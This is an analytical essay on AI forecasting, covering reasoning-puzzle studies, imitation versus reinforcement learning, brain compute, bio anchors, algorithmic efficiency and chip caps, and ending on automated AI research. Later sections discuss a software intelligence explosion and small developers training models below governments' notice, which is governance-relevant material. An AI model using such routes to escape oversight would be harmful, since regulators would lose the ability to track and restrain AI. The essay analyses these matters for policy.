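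The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. The team collected 25 answers from each model at each size, allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. They also ran versions of the same models that answered without a long reasoning phase.

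On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both scored zero on the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, but models began to fail at around eight, where the solution has 255 moves. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the team put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same point.

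The errors did not closely match the puzzles' difficulty. Claude made around 100 correct moves with ten discs, but made an error within 50 moves with twelve. On the river puzzle, which takes 11 moves to solve, it made only about four correct moves before an error. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, and so were rare in the models' training data. Byrnes would expect this, since a system that learns by imitation should do best on what appears most often in its training data.

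*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote, identified a clear mistake in Apple's scoring. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Apple scored models as failing those cases. The mistake doesn't explain why models failed with three pairs, since that version has a solution.

Lawsen also argued that the models were reaching their output limit. At about ten tokens a move, a 12-disc solution takes around 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit of 64,000, while a 13-disc solution doesn't. But eight discs take only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse at that size, as Lawsen acknowledged. Lawsen's explanation for the smaller puzzles is that models stop before they reach the limit. In someone else's replication, a model had written that it would stop to avoid making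 the answer too long. Stopping early would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move in the middle of one.

Small slips could account for many of the illegal moves. If a model gets each token right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, its chance of getting all *T* tokens right is *p*ᵀ. With one slip per thousand tokens, the chance of a perfect answer is 73% for five discs, 8% for eight and almost nothing for ten. Accuracy falls more gradually here than in Apple's results, but it falls even if the model understands the puzzle equally well at every size. Lawsen objects to using this formula as proof of a fundamental limit, because models can notice their limitations and adapt.

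One way to adapt is to write a program. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen had the budget for only a few trials. The models may also have been recalling a program they had seen, because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. But for anyone worried about what an AI system could do, it makes little difference whether the system works through the moves itself or has a computer do it.

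The experiments are good evidence that models of early 2025 were unreliable at long mechanical tasks. Shojaee and colleagues say that the puzzles cover only a narrow range of reasoning, and their results are weak evidence about where later models would fail.

### Imitation and the mathematics of 2026

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also thinks language models are the wrong route to AGI. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), LeCun thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, but will not be a language model. In 2016 LeCun compared machine learning to a cake. Most of the cake is learning to predict raw data, the icing is learning from labelled examples, and the cherry is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. RLHF Book's *Lecture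 5* applies the comparison to current language models, where predicting internet text is still most of the cake, although reinforcement learning may now be more than a cherry in terms of compute.

Developers use reinforcement learning to take models beyond imitation. They give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct answers. In principle this could teach a model things no person knows, but Byrnes doubts that it has done much of this so far. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he estimates that even if half of a model's training compute went into reinforcement learning, that half might supply only 0.01% of the information the model takes in. He also notes that models still reason in mostly readable language, which imitation would produce but reinforcement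 learning does little to preserve. And in one experiment, models without reinforcement learning could generally solve the same problems as models with it if they got about a thousand tries.

Byrnes admits that the experiment used older, open models. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported the opposite, that reinforcement learning let a model solve problems its earlier version never could. Byrnes isn't persuaded, and gives an example of how this might happen without the model learning anything really new. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps, and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the chance to 95% a step, it will succeed about 36% of the time.

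Byrnes is right that this model has only become more reliable at steps it already knew. But a small adjustment turned a hopeless problem into one the model solves about a third of the time, so a share of information is a poor measure of capability. Many dangerous projects are also long chains of steps that somebody already knows how to do.

By the summer of 2026, language models were producing new results in mathematics, including one on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Byrnes responds that mathematicians could quickly understand such results with the concepts they already had. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In training runs of up to 72 hours, it surpassed what people had worked out over centuries. He says reinforcement learning on language models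 has done nothing on that scale.

Then, in November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Nobody had known how to prove this or that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, so the two proofs together rule out a ceiling at existing human knowledge. A weaker version of the claim could still be true. AI might be able to combine human ideas in new ways but not build a whole new field by itself, the way mathematicians built number theory over 200 years. No model has yet passed Byrnes's test of running a company without help, or even met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

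Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis to answer critics who asked why nobody had found a far better algorithm if one exists. He replied that the hypothesis had gone unproved for a very long time, despite a $1 million prize, and that its proof might still turn out to be simple. He also predicted that language models would be no more than a useful tool in the search for the new algorithm, like a software library. If AI can now settle problems that mathematicians failed to solve for generations, it may well do more than that. Byrnes would then have been wrong about language models, and the successor he fears could arrive sooner.

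Alexander argues that needing a new paradigm wouldn't delay advanced AI by much. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which the chance of waiting more than *t* further years for something, after *a* years without it, is *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*). The last advance as big as the transformer came nine years ago, which gives a 50% chance of another within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010, there is a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. The rule doesn't account for what researchers are working on, so these numbers are only a starting point. Alexander thinks they overestimate the wait, because the number of AI researchers is growing so fast.

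### The compute in a human lifetime

Byrnes's claim that brain-like AI will need little compute depends on how much computation a brain does. Jake Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, estimates in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that the brain uses between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP in its first 30 years. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so this is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. Byrnes's figure for training is a fifth of Cannell's low estimate for the 30-year total.

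A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost roughly $200,000 and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. If prices have fallen at that rate since the essay came out, the same compute would cost between $110,000 and $200,000 in late 2026. The table uses the original $200,000 estimate.

| | FLOP | Cost | Time on 100 H100s at full rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
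| Byrnes's guess for human-level AI | 2 × 10²² | $13,000 | 2 days |
| Human lifetime, low estimate | 10²³ | $67,000 | 12 days |
| Human lifetime, high estimate | 10²⁵ | $6.7 million | 3.2 years |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $13 million | 6.4 years |

Even a small company could afford the high estimate of the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. Training GPT-4 took more than that, and GPT-4 still could not do everything a person can, so the amount of computation can't be the only difference between AI and people.

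Cannell thinks part of the difference comes from how brains and language models use their compute. He estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about ten tokens a second, or 10 billion in a lifetime, while GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand times as many. With the same amount of compute, a developer can train a huge network on one lifetime of experience or a network a hundredth of the size on a hundred times as much. Today's models store far more facts than any person does because developers chose to train smaller networks on more data.

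Cannell also counts memory traffic, which is a more serious problem for Byrnes. The brain moves between 10²³ and 10²⁵ bytes in 30 years, about one byte per operation. An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so if brain-like AI had to move as much data as a brain does, 100 H100s would need more than nine years instead of 12 days, even at the low estimate. Developers usually avoid this problem by processing many examples at once, but an algorithm that learned from one experience at a time, as a person does, couldn't do this. Byrnes expects many copies to learn in parallel and pool what they learn. That might solve the problem, but nobody can tell until the algorithm exists.

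### Whether brains leave much room for improvement

Cannell and Byrnes both think the brain runs a fairly simple, general learning algorithm, and that human brains are mostly scaled-up versions of other primates' brains. But Cannell thinks deep learning researchers have already found most of that algorithm, and that intelligence now depends mainly on training compute. He expects human-level AI to need about as much training compute as GPT-4 did, and superintelligence to need far more.

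Cannell was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could improve itself very rapidly. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows, which would leave a lot of room for improvement. Cannell replied that this compares the brain with simple switches. The work of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, is closer to multiplying and adding analogue values, which takes far more energy, and sending signals along wiring takes energy too. He concludes that brains are already close to the best that conventional hardware can do, so a machine that redesigned itself would soon run out of gains.

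Readers replied that efficiency was irrelevant, because a skull limits a brain to about 20 watts, while an AI developer can fill a factory with chips and connect it to a power station. If Cannell is right about energy, superintelligence will be too expensive to run in the basement Byrnes describes, but a large company could still run it in a data centre.

The performance of other designs gives Cannell some support. Another comment on Byrnes's essay lists alternatives to the transformer, such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, that match its performance without clearly beating it. The commenter concludes that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Byrnes can cite the older LSTM design, whose scaling curve differs from the transformer's, as evidence that the algorithm matters. Developers have also mostly trained these alternatives on the same task, predicting human text. If imitation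 is the bottleneck, as Byrnes believes, every design trained that way would be limited by it.

### Whether the successor would arrive suddenly

The most detailed reply to Byrnes, posted under *Foom & Doom 1*, accepts that a much better algorithm may exist but disputes how it would arrive. It argues that somebody will have a worse version before anyone has the complete one. The worse version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime. On Cannell's estimates, that is 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly one to a hundred times the size of the largest training runs so far, so only the companies with the most chips could build it. Developers would probably combine it with language models to make it useful early. The reply predicts that one of these companies would automate large parts of AI research with the combined system more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence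 on a gaming GPU.

Go gives a rough idea of how long an AI takes to cross the range of human ability. From the training record of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, the reply estimates that going from a skilled player to well beyond the best in the world takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. A company with enough spare chips could do that quickly, though hardly in a single step.

Another commenter adds that natural selection keeps only changes that help straight away, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers who found half of them should then have something that half works. A third commenter doubts that this follows. Engineers developed the steam engine through many cruder working machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

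Byrnes answers that a half-finished version wouldn't impress anyone, because language models would already do everything it could. By the time it did something they couldn't, it would be nearly complete. He adds that anyone who expects slow progress has to name the obstacle, and he can't see one. One obstacle proposed in the reply is the work of making an algorithm a thousand times more efficient. Software for language models has been improving about threefold to tenfold a year, and at those rates a thousandfold gain takes about three to six years.

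The gradual version seems more likely, because researchers usually get a new method working badly before they get it working well. Chip controls would then be useful for a time, because governments could watch the few companies able to run the early, inefficient algorithms. As the algorithm improved, the controls would stop being useful, and as many people could use it as Byrnes expects.

### Biological anchors

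Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which Alexander reviews in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), was the most influential attempt to use brain comparisons to forecast when AGI would arrive. Cotra estimated the compute AGI would need by taking a weighted average of several guesses. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied in how far ahead the AI would have to plan. The largest counted all the computation in animal brains over the history of evolution. She then projected how fast spending would grow, chips would get cheaper and software would improve. By these estimates, developers would have enough compute for AGI in the 2050s.

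Much of this has held up. Spending and chip prices have moved roughly as Cotra projected, capabilities have risen fairly smoothly with effective compute, and by early 2026 no new paradigm had changed the trend. But her estimate of software progress was much too low. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and the actual factor has been about 3.

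Cotra's main source for her estimate of software progress was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They found that by 2019 a program needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra lowered the rate further because she thought researchers would make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined test than on AGI. Later research suggested the opposite, because progress tends to be slower on easy tasks, where people have already made the simple improvements, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had acknowledged that software progress was the part of her model she had spent the least time on.

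Altogether, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it has grown about 10.7-fold. Over six years that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700. John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson and got 2030 as the date for AGI. That date is a forecast that relies on the original model's assumption that enough effective compute will produce AGI.

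The choice of anchor mattered much less. Alexander found that the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out, and that using only the most plausible one, a human brain planning hours or days ahead, barely changed the result. Byrnes's algorithm would also have little effect on a forecast of this kind. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, a sudden thousandfold gain in efficiency would bring the leading developers' date forward by about three years. The same gain would matter far more to a group with ten H100s, which otherwise could not expect to train such a system for a very long time.

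## From LSTMs to transformers and where efficiency gains come from

Before the transformer appeared in 2017, leading language models used an architecture called long short-term memory (LSTM). Switching to transformers produced the largest gain in training efficiency that researchers have traced to a single change in language models. That gain may have been far larger for developers with many chips than for those with few. If most software progress is like this, copying a leader's methods helps a small developer much less than the simple formula for effective compute implies.

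An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a memory, which is a list of numbers that it updates after every token. For each number, the update is

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new information

The gates are values between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current token and its own previous output. A forget gate near 1 keeps the stored value, and an input gate near 0 shuts out the new token. In the earlier sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, information about the trophy has to survive every update until the network reaches "it". If the forget gate stays at 0.9, 35% of a stored value is left after ten tokens and less than 0.003% after a hundred. Training can push the gate closer to 1, but everything worth keeping from a long text still has to fit into a memory of fixed size.

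A transformer keeps a separate representation of every position, and attention can fetch information directly from any of them. It is also much quicker to train on many chips, because the whole training text is available from the start and the transformer can process all its positions at once. An LSTM has to finish the 999th token before it can process the thousandth, however much hardware the developer has. The design that makes transformers faster to train also limits how many steps they can take in a row.

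FLOP counts don't capture the transformer's speed advantage over the LSTM, because a chip does no arithmetic while it waits. The experiments below compare how well the two architectures learn from the same number of operations.

### Swapping one component at a time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made the training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which algorithms were responsible. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. At their target loss of 5.3, a model typically gives the correct token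 a probability of about 1 in 200.

| Component | Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function, the non-linear step in each layer | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Normalisation, which keeps values in a workable range | After each operation to before it | 1.87× |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights | SGD to AdamW | 1.87× |
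| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments over time | Three common schedules | Under 1.05× |

These gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" transformer with four older components at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.43 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare the separate tests to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did because the parts don't suit each other, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

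Altogether, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale (7.9 times in a later revision of the paper). From other research, the team took further factors of 2 for mixture of experts (a design that runs only part of the network on each token), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, the 6.3 and these factors come to about 60, which left a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

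### A gain that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 11 million weights for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. The transformer's advantage grew as the models improved. At a loss of 4.4, where the correct token typically gets a probability of about 1 in 80, the transformer was 26 times as efficient as the LSTM. Epoch AI places the two measurements at about 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. But the modern and Retro transformers improved with scale at almost the same rate as each other, and so did transformers trained with the two optimisers.

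This gain is scale-dependent, so the efficiency gain in the formula for effective compute varies with how much compute a developer uses.

The other scale-dependent change the team identified was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token, so a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model and data should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per weight. The correction is known as Chinchilla rebalancing, after their model.

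GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule, the same compute should have gone into about 51 billion weights and a trillion tokens. Kaplan's team made this mistake partly because they tested small models, where it had little effect. Gundlach and colleagues used published scaling laws to calculate the benefit of correcting it, without training any models. They estimated an efficiency gain of 3.7 times at the compute of a leading 2023 model and nearly 10 times at that of a leading 2025 model.

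### Extending the line to 10²³ FLOP

To estimate what the transformer is worth in a large training run, someone has to assume how its advantage keeps growing. The usual assumption is a power law, in which the gain is proportional to compute raised to a fixed exponent. The two measurements give an exponent of

log(26 ÷ 6.3) ÷ log(3 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.42

and the gain at 10²³ FLOP is then

26 × (10²³ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁶))^0.42 ≈ 14,000

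Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs instead of two points and included mixture of experts. They estimated a total efficiency gain of 21,400 times at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute they assume for a leading model in 2025. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 846, Chinchilla rebalancing for nearly 10, and everything else for about 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, which the team uses because the gains multiply, the first two make up 91% of the total. The same method gives a gain of 6,930 times for 2023, which is much closer to the 22,000 that the team set out to explain.

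But no LSTM in the experiments used as much as 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extends the trend at least a millionfold beyond the data. Over that range, small differences in how the data are read can change the estimate greatly. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the same experiments showed a gain of about 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times at 10¹⁷. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.33 and gives a gain of only about 2,800 times at 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the earlier estimate.

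The steeper line already looks too high at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where it implies a gain of about 290 times. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues of 20 to 50 times at roughly that scale, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives 10 to 50 times "at large scale". The line compares LSTMs with a modern transformer rather than the original one, which explains only a small part of the difference.

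The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful scaling and training. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Their LSTMs learned from corrections that reached back at most 32 tokens, while the transformers could use all 128 tokens in each piece of text, which may have widened the gap between the two.

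The transformer's advantage over LSTMs probably grows with scale, though studies don't all agree. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech. Bansal and colleagues found little difference in translation, but they compared transformers with hybrids of the two designs. Any estimate of how much the advantage has grown by 10²³ FLOP is close to a guess.

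### What a small developer gains

Byrnes explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) how a scale-dependent gain can look like continuing discovery. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only increased the size of their training runs, their efficiency relative to LSTMs would have kept improving every year without any new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues similarly calculate that, for a series of ever larger modern transformers, efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

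A developer whose compute stays fixed gets none of this growth. Forethought estimates from the paper's figures that efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers who kept up with the leaders, but only 155-fold for anyone who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait about two years for a tenfold efficiency improvement at the faster rate, and more than three and a half years at the slower one. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers, which everyone has already made.

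The paper may understate how much efficiency gains depend on scale. It treats mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought points to two other studies that both find the gain grows with compute. Their estimates of its size disagree badly, since one is a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other is a factor of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

Scale also affects which ideas researchers notice. A sixfold gain is easy to see at any scale, but other methods show little or no benefit until the training run is large. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. A developer without enough chips for a large test can't tell which methods will help at large scale. Forethought adds that good scale-dependent methods become harder to miss as leading developers use more compute. With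 the compute of 2026, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

### Estimates of yearly progress

Most estimates of software progress come from published models instead of controlled experiments. One approach is to choose a level of capability, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that amount falls. Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). Depending on the level of capability, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2 to about 30,000 a year. The median was 16, and a weighted average was nearly 60. When a critic suggested that two unusually inefficient models had distorted the result, Scher removed them, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that those models didn't explain the result but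 still thought the method was unreliable.

The other approach fits an equation to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the software. To measure *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same method. On average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

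The answer depends heavily on *k*. It is 4 times a year with the value from Meta's Llama 2 models and 20 times a year with the value from Llama 3.1. If compute helps less than the team thought, better software has to explain more of the improvement. The equation also assumes that a gain is the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used statistical models of this general kind.

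| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Statistical model, 2012–2023, main phase of training only | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model of combined benchmark scores | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's judgement, covering all training | 10× | 2–50× |
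| Scher | Least compute used to reach each score | 16× (median); own forecast 20× | 2–200× for the forecast |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of 2 to 6 times a year for efficiency gains, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. The difference matters a great deal for access, because a hundredfold fall in the compute needed to build a given model would take more than four years at 3 times a year, a year and a half at 20 times, and 13 or 14 months at 60 times.

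Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher measures how quickly developers catch up with the leader on a given capability, which they can do partly by training on the leader's outputs. The catch-up rate is therefore weak evidence of how fast the leaders could advance on the same chips. Newer models have also had more training on the kinds of questions in benchmarks, so their scores may overstate their improvement at other work. On the other hand, the older studies mostly leave out post-training. On some science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute, although they also used more compute to answer each question.

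Estimates from inside companies aren't necessarily clearer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, but Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. For example, if a company buys more chips and the connections between them slow everything down, its engineers might restore the old speed and record an efficiency gain of 1.5 times. An outsider who counts all the new chips as extra compute has already included that gain.

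Scher's catch-up rate is the most relevant of these numbers for judging who can build a given system, because later developers can learn from earlier ones. The rate is hard to reconcile with the claim that small developers gain little from software progress, unless their gains come from something other than architecture.

### Better data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3, a later and much more capable model. The two have almost the same architecture and training method. But Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions chosen to teach the skills that developers test. Developers also pay doctors, scientists and other experts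 to write problems and worked answers. Millidge estimated that two companies supplying such material, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

Millidge was arguing from experience and said he had no detailed evidence. He suggested training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and his co-author Han did much the same in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They took one openly published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was for OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the newest came from across the web, filtered by a program that had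 learned which pages make models better.

On ten fairly easy tests at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. Changing both improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, which is less than the 44 expected from multiplying the separate gains. The gains from data and recipes overlap, much as the gains from separate components did in Gundlach and colleagues' tests.

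The result supports Millidge for small models, but filtering may matter less for large ones. A small model has limited capacity, so low-quality text in its training data crowds out useful material, while a large model can absorb far more text. Patel and Han also argue that efficiency is the wrong measure of many model improvements. Some of the most important ones stopped large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, which makes almost no difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Most of the datasets they tested are drawn from the same web archive, so the gains from filtering will eventually run out.

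Byrnes gives data the largest share in another comparison. Nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. The three factors other than hardware multiply to 100 over seven years, or 1.9 times a year.

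Byrnes estimates that learning algorithms have become less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, excluding gains from the transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing. To him, this suggests that researchers quickly get close to the best an approach can do. If the same is true of the brain-like algorithm he expects, the first working version might not need years of improvement before it runs on a few chips. He admits that one example is weak evidence.

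Gundlach and colleagues can account for efficiency gains of 2.2 times a year, so all three studies that break progress into its parts give lower rates than the studies of published models. These three mostly leave out post-training, and two of them concern small models, so they don't show that the higher rates are wrong. But they make it unlikely that better architectures and optimisers have raised efficiency by anything like 10 times a year.

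Better data also depends less on chips than a scale-dependent architecture does. In an early 2026 review, Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more readily than scale does. A small developer can download public datasets for free, but not the problems that a leading company has paid experts to write.

### The compute needed for discovery

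Whether a limit on chips would slow software progress also depends on how much compute researchers need to find new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) looked at 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used in the main training phase of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models these were based on. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. He also recorded how fast the researchers' hardware was, since some methods need many chips at once but only for a short test.

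Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. All the experiments in the original transformer paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 at full rated speed could do in 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount. Some of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so the researchers didn't have to train a whole model to see whether the results were as good.

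Barnett found that limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting them to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. If anything, the method overstates the effect of caps, because researchers short of compute could run smaller experiments or let their chips run for longer.

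However, among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, such innovations will need a median of about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and hardware equivalent to a median of about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level, 10 to 100 times below what the leading developers used in 2025, might slow research.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, unpublished work inside companies and later tests at larger scale. These omissions could be large. OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other development work, not final training runs. A company might have managed with less compute for this work, but nobody knows how much less.

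The study also counts every innovation equally, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that two of them, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, matter far more than the rest. The transformer paper's experiments used about a fiftieth of GPT-2's training compute, so a cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed them. Discovering the Chinchilla rule took many large training runs, and Byrnes thinks the expense is one reason nobody corrected Kaplan's mistake for two years. Both innovations help mainly in large runs. A cap in 2017 would therefore have kept developers from getting most of the transformer's benefit, though it probably would not have prevented its invention.

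Barnett thinks a cap might also encourage researchers to develop methods that take little compute to discover and work well in small models. Those methods would be most useful to anyone training a model on too few chips for a government to notice.

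## Automated AI research on a fixed stock of chips

Barnett's evidence suggests that a cap on experiment compute would slow human researchers only somewhat. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) considers a more extreme case, in which AI systems do all the research and the number of chips never rises.

A developer with such systems could run far more copies of them than it has leading researchers, so progress would speed up at once. It might then keep speeding up, because a better algorithm lets the same chips run more copies, and the extra copies find the next improvement sooner. If this feedback is strong enough, AI progress accelerates without any new hardware, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion. They think it could produce dramatically more capable systems within months. Scarce chips would then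 do little to slow AI, and regulators who only tracked chips would miss most of the progress.

### Feedback and diminishing returns

Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the simplest model of this, which has one parameter, *r*, doubling the total research effort spent so far multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ.

Suppose *r* is 1.5. When cumulative effort doubles, efficiency rises 2.8-fold, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in 71% of the time the last one took, and each later doubling shortens by the same ratio. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold while the work doubles, so each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. At *r* = 1, the workforce grows as fast as the work, and each doubling takes the same amount of time.

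To estimate *r*, a researcher can count how many times efficiency doubled in the past for each doubling of research effort. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles every six months, a compromise between an Epoch AI estimate of about eight months for training and an informal estimate of 3.6 months for the cost of running them. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers. Software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown, so they concluded that *r* is probably above 1.

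Other kinds of software have improved at very different rates. Training efficiency doubled about every 4 months for programs that play Go and every 16 months for image classifiers. In a study of algorithms in general, nearly half of the types had hardly improved on large problems over several decades. The record of language models might therefore be a poor guide to how fast an entirely new approach to AI would improve.

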